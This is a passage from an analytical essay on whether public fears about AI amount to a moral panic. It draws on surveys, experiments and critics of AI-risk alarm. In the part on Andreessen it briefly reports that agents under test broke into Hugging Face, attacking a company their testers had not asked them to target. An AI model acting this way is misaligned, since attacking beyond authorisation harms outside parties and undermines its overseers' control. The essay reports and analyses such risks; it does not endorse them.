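A critic who thinks fear of disempowerment is a defence of moral order can point to the English aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital won't keep people in power, because the aristocracy owned plenty of land and still lost its influence to industrialists. Most of the landowners stayed healthy and many stayed rich. They felt that the world was ending, and hardly anyone now thinks it was. On this view, people who can't bear machines making the decisions resemble a duke who can't bear a mill owner sitting in Parliament, because they believe in a hierarchy with humans at the top and are upset that it is changing.

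Some people probably do fear this, and their fear for human uniqueness concerns the moral order. But the comparison leaves out that the aristocrats went from having a much larger say than other people to having a roughly equal one, while people in the comfortable world end with none.

Two changes to the imagined world help to separate rank from influence. In one, the systems treat humans as royalty. They bow, hold parades in people's honour and teach every machine that humans are the highest form of life, but they still build the dam. Somebody who cared about rank would be fairly content, while the townspeople would be as powerless as before. In the other, nobody bows, and people and AI systems settle public questions together, each side with a real chance of persuading the other. Somebody who cared about rank would hate this, but a person who wanted only a say might accept it. (The details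 would matter a lot, since a company can copy an AI system a million times and could easily outvote everyone.)

Disempowerment is arguably a material hazard, because influence keeps people safe. People value the vote largely because governments that can lose elections are less likely to let them starve. If the comfortable world stopped being comfortable, its inhabitants could do nothing about it. This is a good reason to fear losing influence even while life is pleasant, and probably the one that would move most people. But safety isn't all that matters, because an unbreakable guarantee of food and medicine would not have fully satisfied the doctor's wife in Zurich.

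That leaves loss of political standing as a third kind of threat. The main argument against treating it as one is that the loss may be bad only by one group's values. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures. Some Swiss women campaigned against their own right to vote, and some people today would gladly let a wise machine govern and never think about politics again.

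Political standing nevertheless differs from a particular moral code, because people with opposite codes all need it. A Catholic who wants to restrict abortion and a socialist who wants to nationalise the banks both lose when nobody listens to them. People who would happily give up their say can stop voting without taking the vote from anybody else, but a permanent transfer of power would also bind their neighbours and everyone born later. The loss of political standing is not as universally regretted as death, but far more people would regret it than would regret the decline of Sunday observance.

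### Evidence that influence is shrinking

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that economists could track workers' share of national income and how many large corporate decisions AI systems make. Political scientists could study whether elections and protests still change what governments do, and whether citizens can still understand the laws. If workers' share of income stayed near 60 per cent while AI took over most office work, this would count heavily against the theory.

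A fall in workers' share of income would not be enough to show that AI was reducing people's political standing. People could own shares in AI companies, or their governments could keep listening to them for other reasons. Where government is poor, the problem may also predate AI. Researchers would need to find that officials paid less attention to citizens in places where the government had come to need them less.

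Permanence is even harder to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people often delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back, so heavy reliance on AI is not yet disempowerment. A city that lets software run its traffic lights can switch to another supplier or put a police officer at the junction. People would be permanently disempowered only if they had no realistic way to recover their say, and a long time without it does not show that they have none. Swiss women, for example, got the vote more than a century after the federal state was founded in 1848.

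## Objections to AI that do concern moral order

Some people object to uses of AI that would injure nobody and change nobody's say in public affairs. A Catholic may think it wrong for a chatbot to hear confessions, however good its advice. A woman may feel cheated when she learns that a program wrote the poem she read at her father's funeral, although the mourners liked it. Both believe in a boundary between what a machine may do and what only a person should do. Such boundaries are part of the moral order, so the theory of moral panic ought to fit these objections better than a fear of being killed.

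### Companions, pictures and essays

Some worries about AI companions are about physical harm and don't depend on any view of boundaries or friendship. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of the company's chatbots for months, killed himself.

Suppose a seventy-year-old widower talks to a chatbot every evening and calls it his girlfriend. He still sees his friends, and he is happier than he was a year ago. Many people would still think something had gone wrong, perhaps because they think love requires someone who could have turned him down. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, a critique of public resistance to AI, note that fears about companions isolating people have often proved exaggerated. That is reassuring about loneliness, but it doesn't address the objection that the widower has only an imitation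 of love.

Complaints about machine-made art are just as mixed. Illustrators object that companies trained image generators on their pictures without permission, and that clients have stopped hiring them. Other people, including some who have never sold a drawing, think that a picture made without intent isn't art. A researcher who studies how the brain responds to beauty wrote in Scientific American that people become less comfortable with AI art as they learn more about the datasets, training and prompts behind it. So the unease can't come simply from ignorance, although learning about the datasets may strengthen the complaint about permission more than the complaint that the pictures aren't art.

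The offence is clearer with students. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates for a 2025 report and found that 88 per cent had used AI in some way for assessed work and 18 per cent had put AI-generated text directly into it. Submitting a chatbot's essay as one's own is dishonest by almost anyone's standards, but asking a chatbot to explain a hard article may be against the rules at one university and recommended at another.

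Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay from an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston, raises a different concern about student writing, that colleges will lose a way of teaching people to think if they stop setting essays. It also argues that people who leave decisions to algorithms will get worse at making them, and that recommendation software reduces the role of lucky accidents in life. Researchers could test the first two claims by taking the software away and seeing how well people think and make decisions without it. The third is partly about what makes a life good, and someone who prefers reliable recommendations may not feel the loss.

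### What the Vatican says belongs to humans

Catholic teaching gives the fullest religious statement of the idea that judgement and dignity belong to humans. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, begins from the belief that intelligence is part of how God made people in his own image. In *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025), the Italian news agency LaPresse quotes the note's view that AI cannot replicate "moral discernment" or form "authentic relationships".

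If a chatbot gave the same advice as a wise priest every time, the Vatican would still deny that it had discerned anything, because on its view discernment belongs to a creature with a conscience. Its claim about what AI cannot do is therefore not quite a prediction that a better machine might refute. Pope Francis drew a practical rule from this view, with no exception for accurate machines, when he told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

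His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. In it he warns that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and undermine what it means to be human, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). Only the last of these warnings is about moral order in the strict sense, and the other two don't depend on religious belief.

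USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference, quotes Leo's distinctive claim that humans "always transcend the sum of their achievements, their data profiles" and any technical simulation. If human worth never depended on being the cleverest thing on Earth, a cleverer machine does not reduce it. But people can treat one another as though worth did depend on performance, for instance by sacking a man of sixty as if he were outdated equipment.

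### Would people object if nobody were harmed?

Several recent studies have examined whether people object to AI on principle, mostly by asking them to imagine that it works well. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated each occupation in their sample twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations in which they supported replacing workers rose from 30 to 58 per cent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

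Participants judged that using AI in a small group of jobs, including those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, was wrong however well it performed. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, reports 23,570 ratings, about 25 for each occupation. That is enough to distinguish ratings of priests from those of cashiers, but not to rank caring jobs reliably against one another.

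Imagining better AI may also not remove the fear of harm, since a parent who hears that a robot now outperforms nursery staff may not believe it. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a different method. It asked 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI, with each person rating 12. Participants ticked whether a use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7.

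Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4 per cent. Of the people who judged a romantic relationship with an AI robot, 97 per cent called it unnatural. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31, with 94 per cent of raters calling it risky and 62 per cent calling it unnatural. People evidently can have both kinds of objection to the same use.

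Those percentages flatter the theory somewhat, because a person who dislikes something may tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the ticks of people who approved of each use with those of people who disapproved. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is still a lot. (The same participants thought it good to thank an AI assistant, and also thought it acceptable to shut down a system that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing.)

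The most direct test of moral conviction is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. They found moral language about AI in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 at levels comparable to those in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food. They also asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent opposed it outright.

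Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral rule. They said they would object whatever the consequences, that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong everywhere. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* also summarises an earlier version of the work, in which most opponents of AI art, companions and legal AI disregarded possible risks and benefits. Yet people who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons for their views.

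It is easy to say in a survey that nothing would change your mind, so the researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. Participants whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less. This makes it hard to dismiss the earlier answers as insincere, though people who dislike AI may also be worse at using it, which would also reduce their use.

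Opponents were a minority for every use, and absolute opponents were a smaller minority. Moral objections also come from people training in technical fields. In *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, a survey of future engineers, 39.8 per cent had a moral objection to some kind of AI or robotics. Their most prominent concern was machines that make decisions in war, criminal justice or medicine without human oversight.

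*People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) reports on four experiments with 2,604 people, in which participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when the advice was identical. Their trust therefore depended on something besides the quality of the advice.

Chan and Kurtis's *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more demanding experiment, registered in May 2026, with a planned sample of 1,500 Americans. The experiment offers participants AI judges or AI weapons that outperform the human system by 1 per cent, then 5 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent, and records who never accepts. Participants can also give up part of a small bonus to change a real donation to a group that campaigns against such systems. If someone refuses every improvement and pays to oppose the system, that would be some evidence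 that their objection isn't about performance.

### Accusing writers of using AI

The hunt for writers who secretly use AI at first looks much like a moral panic. Its folk devil is the fraud who passes off a machine's words as his own. People claim to recognise him by outward signs, much as people in 1964 thought they could tell a Mod by his clothes. One sign was the word "delve", which the investor Paul Graham wrote in April 2024 showed that a text had come from ChatGPT. Nigerians replied that it was an ordinary word in the English they had learned at school.

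Writers do sometimes pass off machine-written text as their own. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions for several weeks because it was receiving too many machine-written stories. In 2025 readers of a self-published fantasy romance found that the author had left in a chatbot's note saying it had rewritten the passage in another novelist's style.

People wrongly suspected of using AI have also faced hostility. In the best-known early case, in December 2022, moderators of Reddit's main art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran because they took his painting for AI work. He offered to show them his working files, but a moderator answered that even if he had painted it himself, he should find a different style. The moderator was objecting to the painting's resemblance to AI work, whether or not Moran had used AI.

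In 2024 the journalist Thomas Germain reported for Gizmodo on freelancers who lost clients after software flagged their articles as AI-generated, though they said they had written the articles themselves. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT cannot tell, but it answered yes, and he threatened to fail much of the class. The university later cleared several students, and at least one admitted to using ChatGPT.

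Accusers' error rates depend heavily on the tool they use. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford (2023) ran seven detection programs on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for foreign students. On average, the programs misclassified 61 per cent of them as machine-made, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren, probably because the foreign students used plainer vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording, the false alarms fell to about 12 per cent, so honest students could lower their risk of being falsely accused by using ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

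Newer programs are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), at the University of Chicago, found that the best commercial detector they tested made very few errors on passages of reasonable length. But even a decent detector can wrongly flag more students than it catches if few are cheating. Suppose a program catches 80 per cent of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the program flags 80 guilty students and 45 innocent ones. If AI wrote only 20, it flags 16 guilty students and 49 innocent ones, so about three in four accusations are false.

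The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of them involving AI. The university disputed the total. It had dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating, and stopped using its detection software in 2025. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her while she was applying for jobs. That was a heavy penalty for a student who had done nothing wrong, but the other three-quarters of the referrals suggest that lecturers were responding to a real problem.

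Other features of a moral panic are missing. There is no consensus among the powerful, since many universities that punish AI use also buy AI tools for their students. The alarm has also not died down on its own, as Cohen would expect, because its cause keeps spreading. The accusations often work like a panic, but the underlying complaint does not. A university can stop finding students guilty based only on a program's output and still treat cheating as harmful.

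The stigma also affects people who are allowed to use AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American remote workers to label images with AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when the person evaluating them for further work could see them doing so, and their work was worse as a result.

### When a moral objection is right

Most people hold some objections that ignore consequences, though a critic may treat such an objection as a sign that someone has stopped thinking. If economists proved that slavery made everybody richer, including the slaves, decent people would still oppose it. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), a follow-up to her research, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

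The history of the word "unnatural" is a reason to be cautious about using it as an objection to AI. People said it about marriages between black and white Americans, and many said it in 1978 about the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Few people now think either objection was sound. It helps to ask whom the act would wrong. A man who sends his wife love letters written by a chatbot as if they were his own deceives her, and she could have good reason to object even if she never found out. It is much harder to say whom a widower with a chatbot girlfriend has wronged.

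AI judges are a harder case. Suppose that human judges convict 20 out of 1,000 innocent defendants and an AI judge convicts 5. A person might still insist on human judges, because a defendant deserves a judge who knows what ten years in prison would mean and who has to answer for the sentence. That is a serious reason, not panic, but acting on it would put 15 more innocent people in prison, and anyone who holds the principle should be willing to tell them so.

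As with AIDS, evidence can settle only part of these disputes. A critic can check how many students cheat or how many convictions are wrong, but low numbers would not settle whether a machine should sentence anyone.

### One protest, several complaints

In 2026, people with quite different objections to AI shared an opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. Data centres need a great deal of electricity and often water. Luccioni and LaCroix cite polls in which most Americans oppose building more of them, and describe the issue as one of the most bipartisan in the November midterm elections. San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand, among others, have temporarily halted construction.

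Protesters' posters show killer robots and surveillance cameras beside statistics on how much water chatbots use. Vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" has no single meaning, so it is often unclear what the protesters are against. They have a point about the posters, but someone carrying a muddled poster can still have a clear complaint.

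Four neighbours at a planning meeting in a dry county might object to a data centre for different reasons. A farmer thinks it will drain his well. A retired teacher is angry that the council negotiated with the company in secret. An illustrator thinks machines should not make pictures, and a programmer is afraid that the models trained there could one day kill everyone. The farmer's complaint is about a material hazard, the teacher's is about political standing, the illustrator's is about the moral order, and the programmer's is about extinction. Any one of them might hold all four.

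There is some evidence for the suspicion that people who complain about water use are really motivated by disgust, since Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that moralisers gave practical reasons. The company could test this by installing a cooling system that recycles its water and seeing who still objects. But even if the illustrator mentions the well only because she hates AI art, a hydrologist should still measure it, because her motive has no effect on the water table.

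Unlike the items in the list that ran from the London shootings to asthma, the neighbours' complaints have a real connection, because the same data centre would use the water and train the models. The neighbours can therefore march together, but they want different things. If the company moved the data centre to a rainy county after an open public hearing there, the farmer would be satisfied and the teacher might be, but the illustrator and the programmer would have to start protesting again somewhere else.

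## The argument that fear of AI catastrophe is a moral panic

Of the four neighbours at the planning meeting, the programmer who fears that AI could kill everyone is the most likely to be told that the fear is a moral panic. The critics who make this charge come from opposite ends of politics, and they disagree about who started the panic and who profits from it.

### Four critics

The best-known version of this argument is an essay that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in June 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z, which invests in AI companies. He claimed that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that AI had now set off a "full-blown" one. In his view, a panic may start with a legitimate concern and inflate it until people can no longer deal sensibly with serious problems. He also called the fear of killer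 AI a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code and has no more wishes than a toaster.

The toaster comparison has been less convincing since July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face. Whatever the agents did or didn't want, they attacked a company their testers had not asked them to attack.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) made a more careful case than Andreessen had a year earlier. Their paper, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, was written for the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology and light regulation. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics make reasonable arguments. They object to scare tactics, which they believe will push politicians into rules that stop useful inventions. The definition of "technopanic" they adopt covers any intense public, political or academic response to a new technology,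 so a well-founded alarm would also count.

In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Tyler Austin Harper (2024), who studies the history of fears about human extinction, compares the present with the 1920s. He writes that a pandemic, a world war and startling new machines had convinced many prominent people that humanity might soon destroy itself. Winston Churchill published an essay in 1924 called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" The Czech playwright Karel Čapek had already written a play in which intelligent robots wipe out humanity. When it opened in Tokyo, a biology professor was so alarmed that he set out to build a benevolent robot.

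The most recent critics, Luccioni and LaCroix (November 2026), are hostile to the AI industry, unlike Andreessen, who is friendly to it. They think the panic about AI helps the companies that build it, because a chief executive who warns that his product could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is. They also think the panic leads the public to argue about imaginary machines and overlook polluted air, lost jobs and stolen artwork.

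Put together, these critics' claims make an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. The reaction to AI looks like a moral panic.
2. The alarm serves the people who spread it.
3. The alarm draws attention away from real harms.
4. Therefore, people have exaggerated the danger.

None of the critics sets out the argument this way. Luccioni and LaCroix come closest, since they defend all three premises. Andreessen relies mainly on the first two, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues on the first and third. Harper accepts the first premise, and he thinks elites foster extinction panics out of anxiety about their own privileges, but he rejects the conclusion for AI. He wants well-funded government programmes and international cooperation on the risk. He uses "panic" to describe the fatalistic conviction that people are too selfish and violent to save themselves, and someone can be very worried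 without sharing it.

### Does the reaction look like a moral panic?

The first premise, that fear of AI catastrophe resembles a moral panic, is ambiguous because it may or may not include disproportion, one of the five features on Goode and Ben-Yehuda's checklist. If a critic counts disproportion as part of the resemblance, the argument assumes its conclusion. If the critic leaves it out, the remaining features are concern, hostility, consensus and volatility, and a real danger can produce all of these.

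Andreessen's history of technology panics has the same weakness. If every important technology sets off a panic, then a panic doesn't show whether a new technology is harmless or dangerous. One of his examples is the car, which now kills more than a million people a year. He concedes that a moral panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about".

Still, checking the resemblance may reveal something about how people came to hold their fears. The press coverage of early 2023 does resemble the reporting from Clacton. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues trace it from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in June 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, whose story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot trying to break up his marriage became one of the paper's most read. By June 2023 *Time* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Two analysts they quote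 describe the coverage as one-upmanship among editors.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list signs of a technopanic, including quasi-religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping controls. These signs don't fit all of their examples. One example is the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote that if superintelligence drove humanity extinct, it would probably be because it "turned competent", with goals that conflicted with ours, and not because it had turned evil. That is a fairly dry claim about causes, even if it is wrong.

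Yudkowsky fits the third sign much better. In a 2023 essay for *Time* he called for an international ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Most people would find this extreme, but readers can't tell whether it is out of proportion without some idea of the danger. The airstrike is the smaller harm if he is right that such a data centre could lead to everyone's death, and an unprovoked act of war if he is wrong.

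**Concern.** People are anxious about AI, but fear of extinction has moved them less than one would expect in a panic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written for campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, reports that messages about extinction have not produced lasting pressure for regulation. According to the paper, people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and do not see how the story relates to their own lives. Their concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The paper supports this with a test of messages on 1,063 people.

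**Hostility.** A moral panic needs a folk devil. Luccioni and LaCroix concede that the panic about AI departs from Cohen's model here, because it targets a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection of commercial software products" instead of stigmatising a marginalised group.

That concession weakens the argument more than its proponents acknowledge. The magistrates of 1964 could punish young people, but nobody can exclude or imprison a machine that doesn't exist yet. Without a folk devil, the fear isn't a moral panic, though it may still be a mistake, like the swine flu scare. Calling the machine "fictional" also assumes that companies couldn't build it, which is what the two sides dispute.

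There is plenty of hostility towards real targets. Luccioni and LaCroix mention students who booed graduation speakers for bringing up AI, and activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. But these people were attacking a wealthy industry, and most of the grievances that Luccioni and LaCroix describe are about work, electricity and water.

The second departure from Cohen concerns the moral entrepreneurs, the people who raise the alarm. In 1964, bishops, magistrates and editors condemned the Mods and Rockers from outside. Luccioni and LaCroix say the main people warning of AI catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and large investors of the companies that make AI.

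This is only partly true. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their warnings got more attention because of their jobs. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues began their collection of the most extreme rhetoric with Yudkowsky, a magazine editor named Michael Cuenco, Tegmark, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, none of whom runs an AI company. Cuenco wanted an indefinite ban, which a company would be unlikely to promote.

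Elites came closest to consensus in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The agreement didn't last. In February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

By 2026 the disagreement was public. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and employees of AI companies resigned and accused their employers of recklessness. Luccioni and LaCroix quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who told the *New York Times* that the first question was whether America or China would lead in AI, not how to limit the risks. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, had written "Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You" for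 the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. Those who doubt that AI could kill everyone include governments, investors and professors.

**Volatility.** The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2023), a think tank in Washington, described a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fears of a new technology rise, peak and then fade as people get used to it. It cited the printing press and the phonograph, and advised politicians to hold off on regulating generative AI until the panic passed.

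For a while, the moral panic argument looked right. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how "we moved on" and began using AI to plan children's birthday parties.

But the subject came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, posted a warning that got more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and Fortune doubts that Coxon's argument was new. Even so, the public had lived with chatbots for almost four years by then and had not calmed down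 as the cycle predicts. ITIF gave no length for the cycle, so a defender can say that the decline is still to come.

Harper's history also gives a reason not to read too much into fading attention. He counts the bouts of nuclear fear during the Cold War as panics, and says they rested on "all-too-real threats". The warheads were still there after each panic passed.

Harper does find in extinction panics the kind of soul-searching that Garland thought essential to a moral panic. Churchill wrote that mankind had acquired the means to exterminate itself "without having improved appreciably in virtue". In such writing, the bomb is evidence of what is wrong with people. Some people talk about AI in a similar way when they say that humanity is too greedy to develop it safely and probably deserves what is coming. That is a judgment on human nature, and Harper is right to call it an excuse for doing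 nothing. MIRI's argument doesn't depend on that judgment, because an AI whose training gave it the wrong goals would be just as dangerous to a virtuous society as to a greedy one.

### Who gains from the alarm

Andreessen divides campaigners for reform into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was wicked, and the bootleggers made money selling it illegally. He says the Bootleggers usually win. For example, after the 2008 financial crisis, sincere reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but Congress passed a long law and those banks grew bigger.

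In his account of AI, the Bootleggers are companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors, along with people whose salaries depend on studying AI risk. He adds that some Baptists help build the technology they fear, and he suspects them of boasting. He recalls John von Neumann's reported remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb, that some people confess to a sin to claim credit for it.

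Luccioni and LaCroix disagree with Andreessen on most points, but they share his criticism of the AI companies. They think licences and costly safety rules could shut out smaller developers, and that calling AI an unprecedented danger gives industry insiders authority over decisions that voters should make. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise observes that companies have centred their pitch to investors on the claim that human-level AI is very near.

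There is some truth in the theory that AI companies use alarm to entrench themselves. Sam Altman told the United States Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models, while OpenAI was building them as fast as it could. But the companies have not consistently behaved as the theory predicts. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety precautions against catastrophe for models costing more than $100 million to train. Small competitors had little to fear from that threshold, so a company using alarm to entrench itself should have liked the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. Perhaps the companies wanted only rules they could write themselves, but in that case their warnings of catastrophe were helping the case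 for a bill they opposed.

Employees are a better test than chief executives, because a warning can cost them their jobs. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter about the dangers of AI, which in their view ranged from deeper inequality to loss of control and possibly human extinction. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take people's shares away for refusing.)

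Several of the resignations are also hard to describe as marketing for the employers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares in the company had vested. Leike's post complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

People who resign can have interests too. They may want attention or a job with a rival, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Some believe strongly in a cause and would look foolish if they gave it up. Andreessen calls the movement an apocalyptic cult, and its members have friends and reputations tied to their predictions. But by this standard everyone in the dispute has interests. Andreessen's firm stands to make a lot of money if the public is relaxed about AI, and the Abundance Institute exists to promote new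 technology.

People's interests affect how far to trust their word. When von Neumann teased Oppenheimer, the bomb had already destroyed two cities, so Oppenheimer's vanity had no bearing on its power. Vaccine manufacturers make more money when parents fear measles, but measles still kills children. A motive is a reason to check a claim, and checking it requires looking at something other than the motive, such as how the AI systems behave or whether the reasoning is sound.

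Andreessen acknowledges that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. But he then questions the motives of those who fear extinction, saying that their position is so unscientific and extreme that he will make an exception for them.

### Does it distract people from other harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested whether talk of future catastrophe weakens concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and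 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present problems such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened.

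The frightening headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, perhaps because reading anything bad about AI makes people think worse of it generally. If the critics were right, that rating should have fallen.

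One result did fit the critics' argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and they applied a correction because that many tests will produce some striking results by luck. After the correction, the probability of seeing a drop that large by chance was 5.1 per cent, just over the conventional limit of 5 per cent. The larger third experiment found a small rise of 0.11 points that could easily have been chance.

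Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the catastrophic harms included the end of humanity. Some participants may have struggled to imagine the catastrophe, or the ten-point scale may have been too narrow to show the difference.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias and unemployment. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants answered after a single reading. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk on the three main measures, since they could give both a ten. But if a legislative committee has time for only one AI bill this year, members who want a law against catastrophe are competing with members who want a law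 against biased hiring software. Hoes is suitably modest in a University of Zurich press release, saying that talk of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Luccioni and LaCroix mostly make the claim about institutions, and no survey of individuals could refute it in that form. They borrow Hall and colleagues' idea that elites under pressure direct public frustration at a convenient target, as the British authorities did with muggers. They argue that when people ask who owns the data, who pays for the electricity and who gets the profits, the companies respond by pointing to a technical problem, how to keep a future AI under control, that only their own engineers are qualified to solve.

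The evidence on institutions is thinner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, calls the question contested. It sets Hoes and Gilardi's finding against an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented social and environmental harms. It also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. By contrast, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds them largely unsupported, because attention to current harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

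Luccioni and LaCroix give some evidence against their own argument. They describe a British law against AI models that generate images of child sexual abuse, a Colorado law on discrimination by automated hiring systems, and the recent halts to data-centre construction. Politicians did all this in the same few years when, on their account, fear of catastrophe was paralysing action on present harms. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers both biased hiring software and the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Governments might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but somebody needs to show that, for instance by tracking where research money and officials' time went.

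In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks *Nature*'s editors why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The risks are connected because a company that rushes out a chatbot without testing whether it encourages suicidal teenagers to kill themselves is unlikely to be more careful with a system that could escape its control. An inspector with the power to demand the company's test results could look for both problems.

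If the critics are right that concern about extinction has taken time away from other harms, that is a serious problem, but it does not show that the alarm is false.

### From the premises to the conclusion

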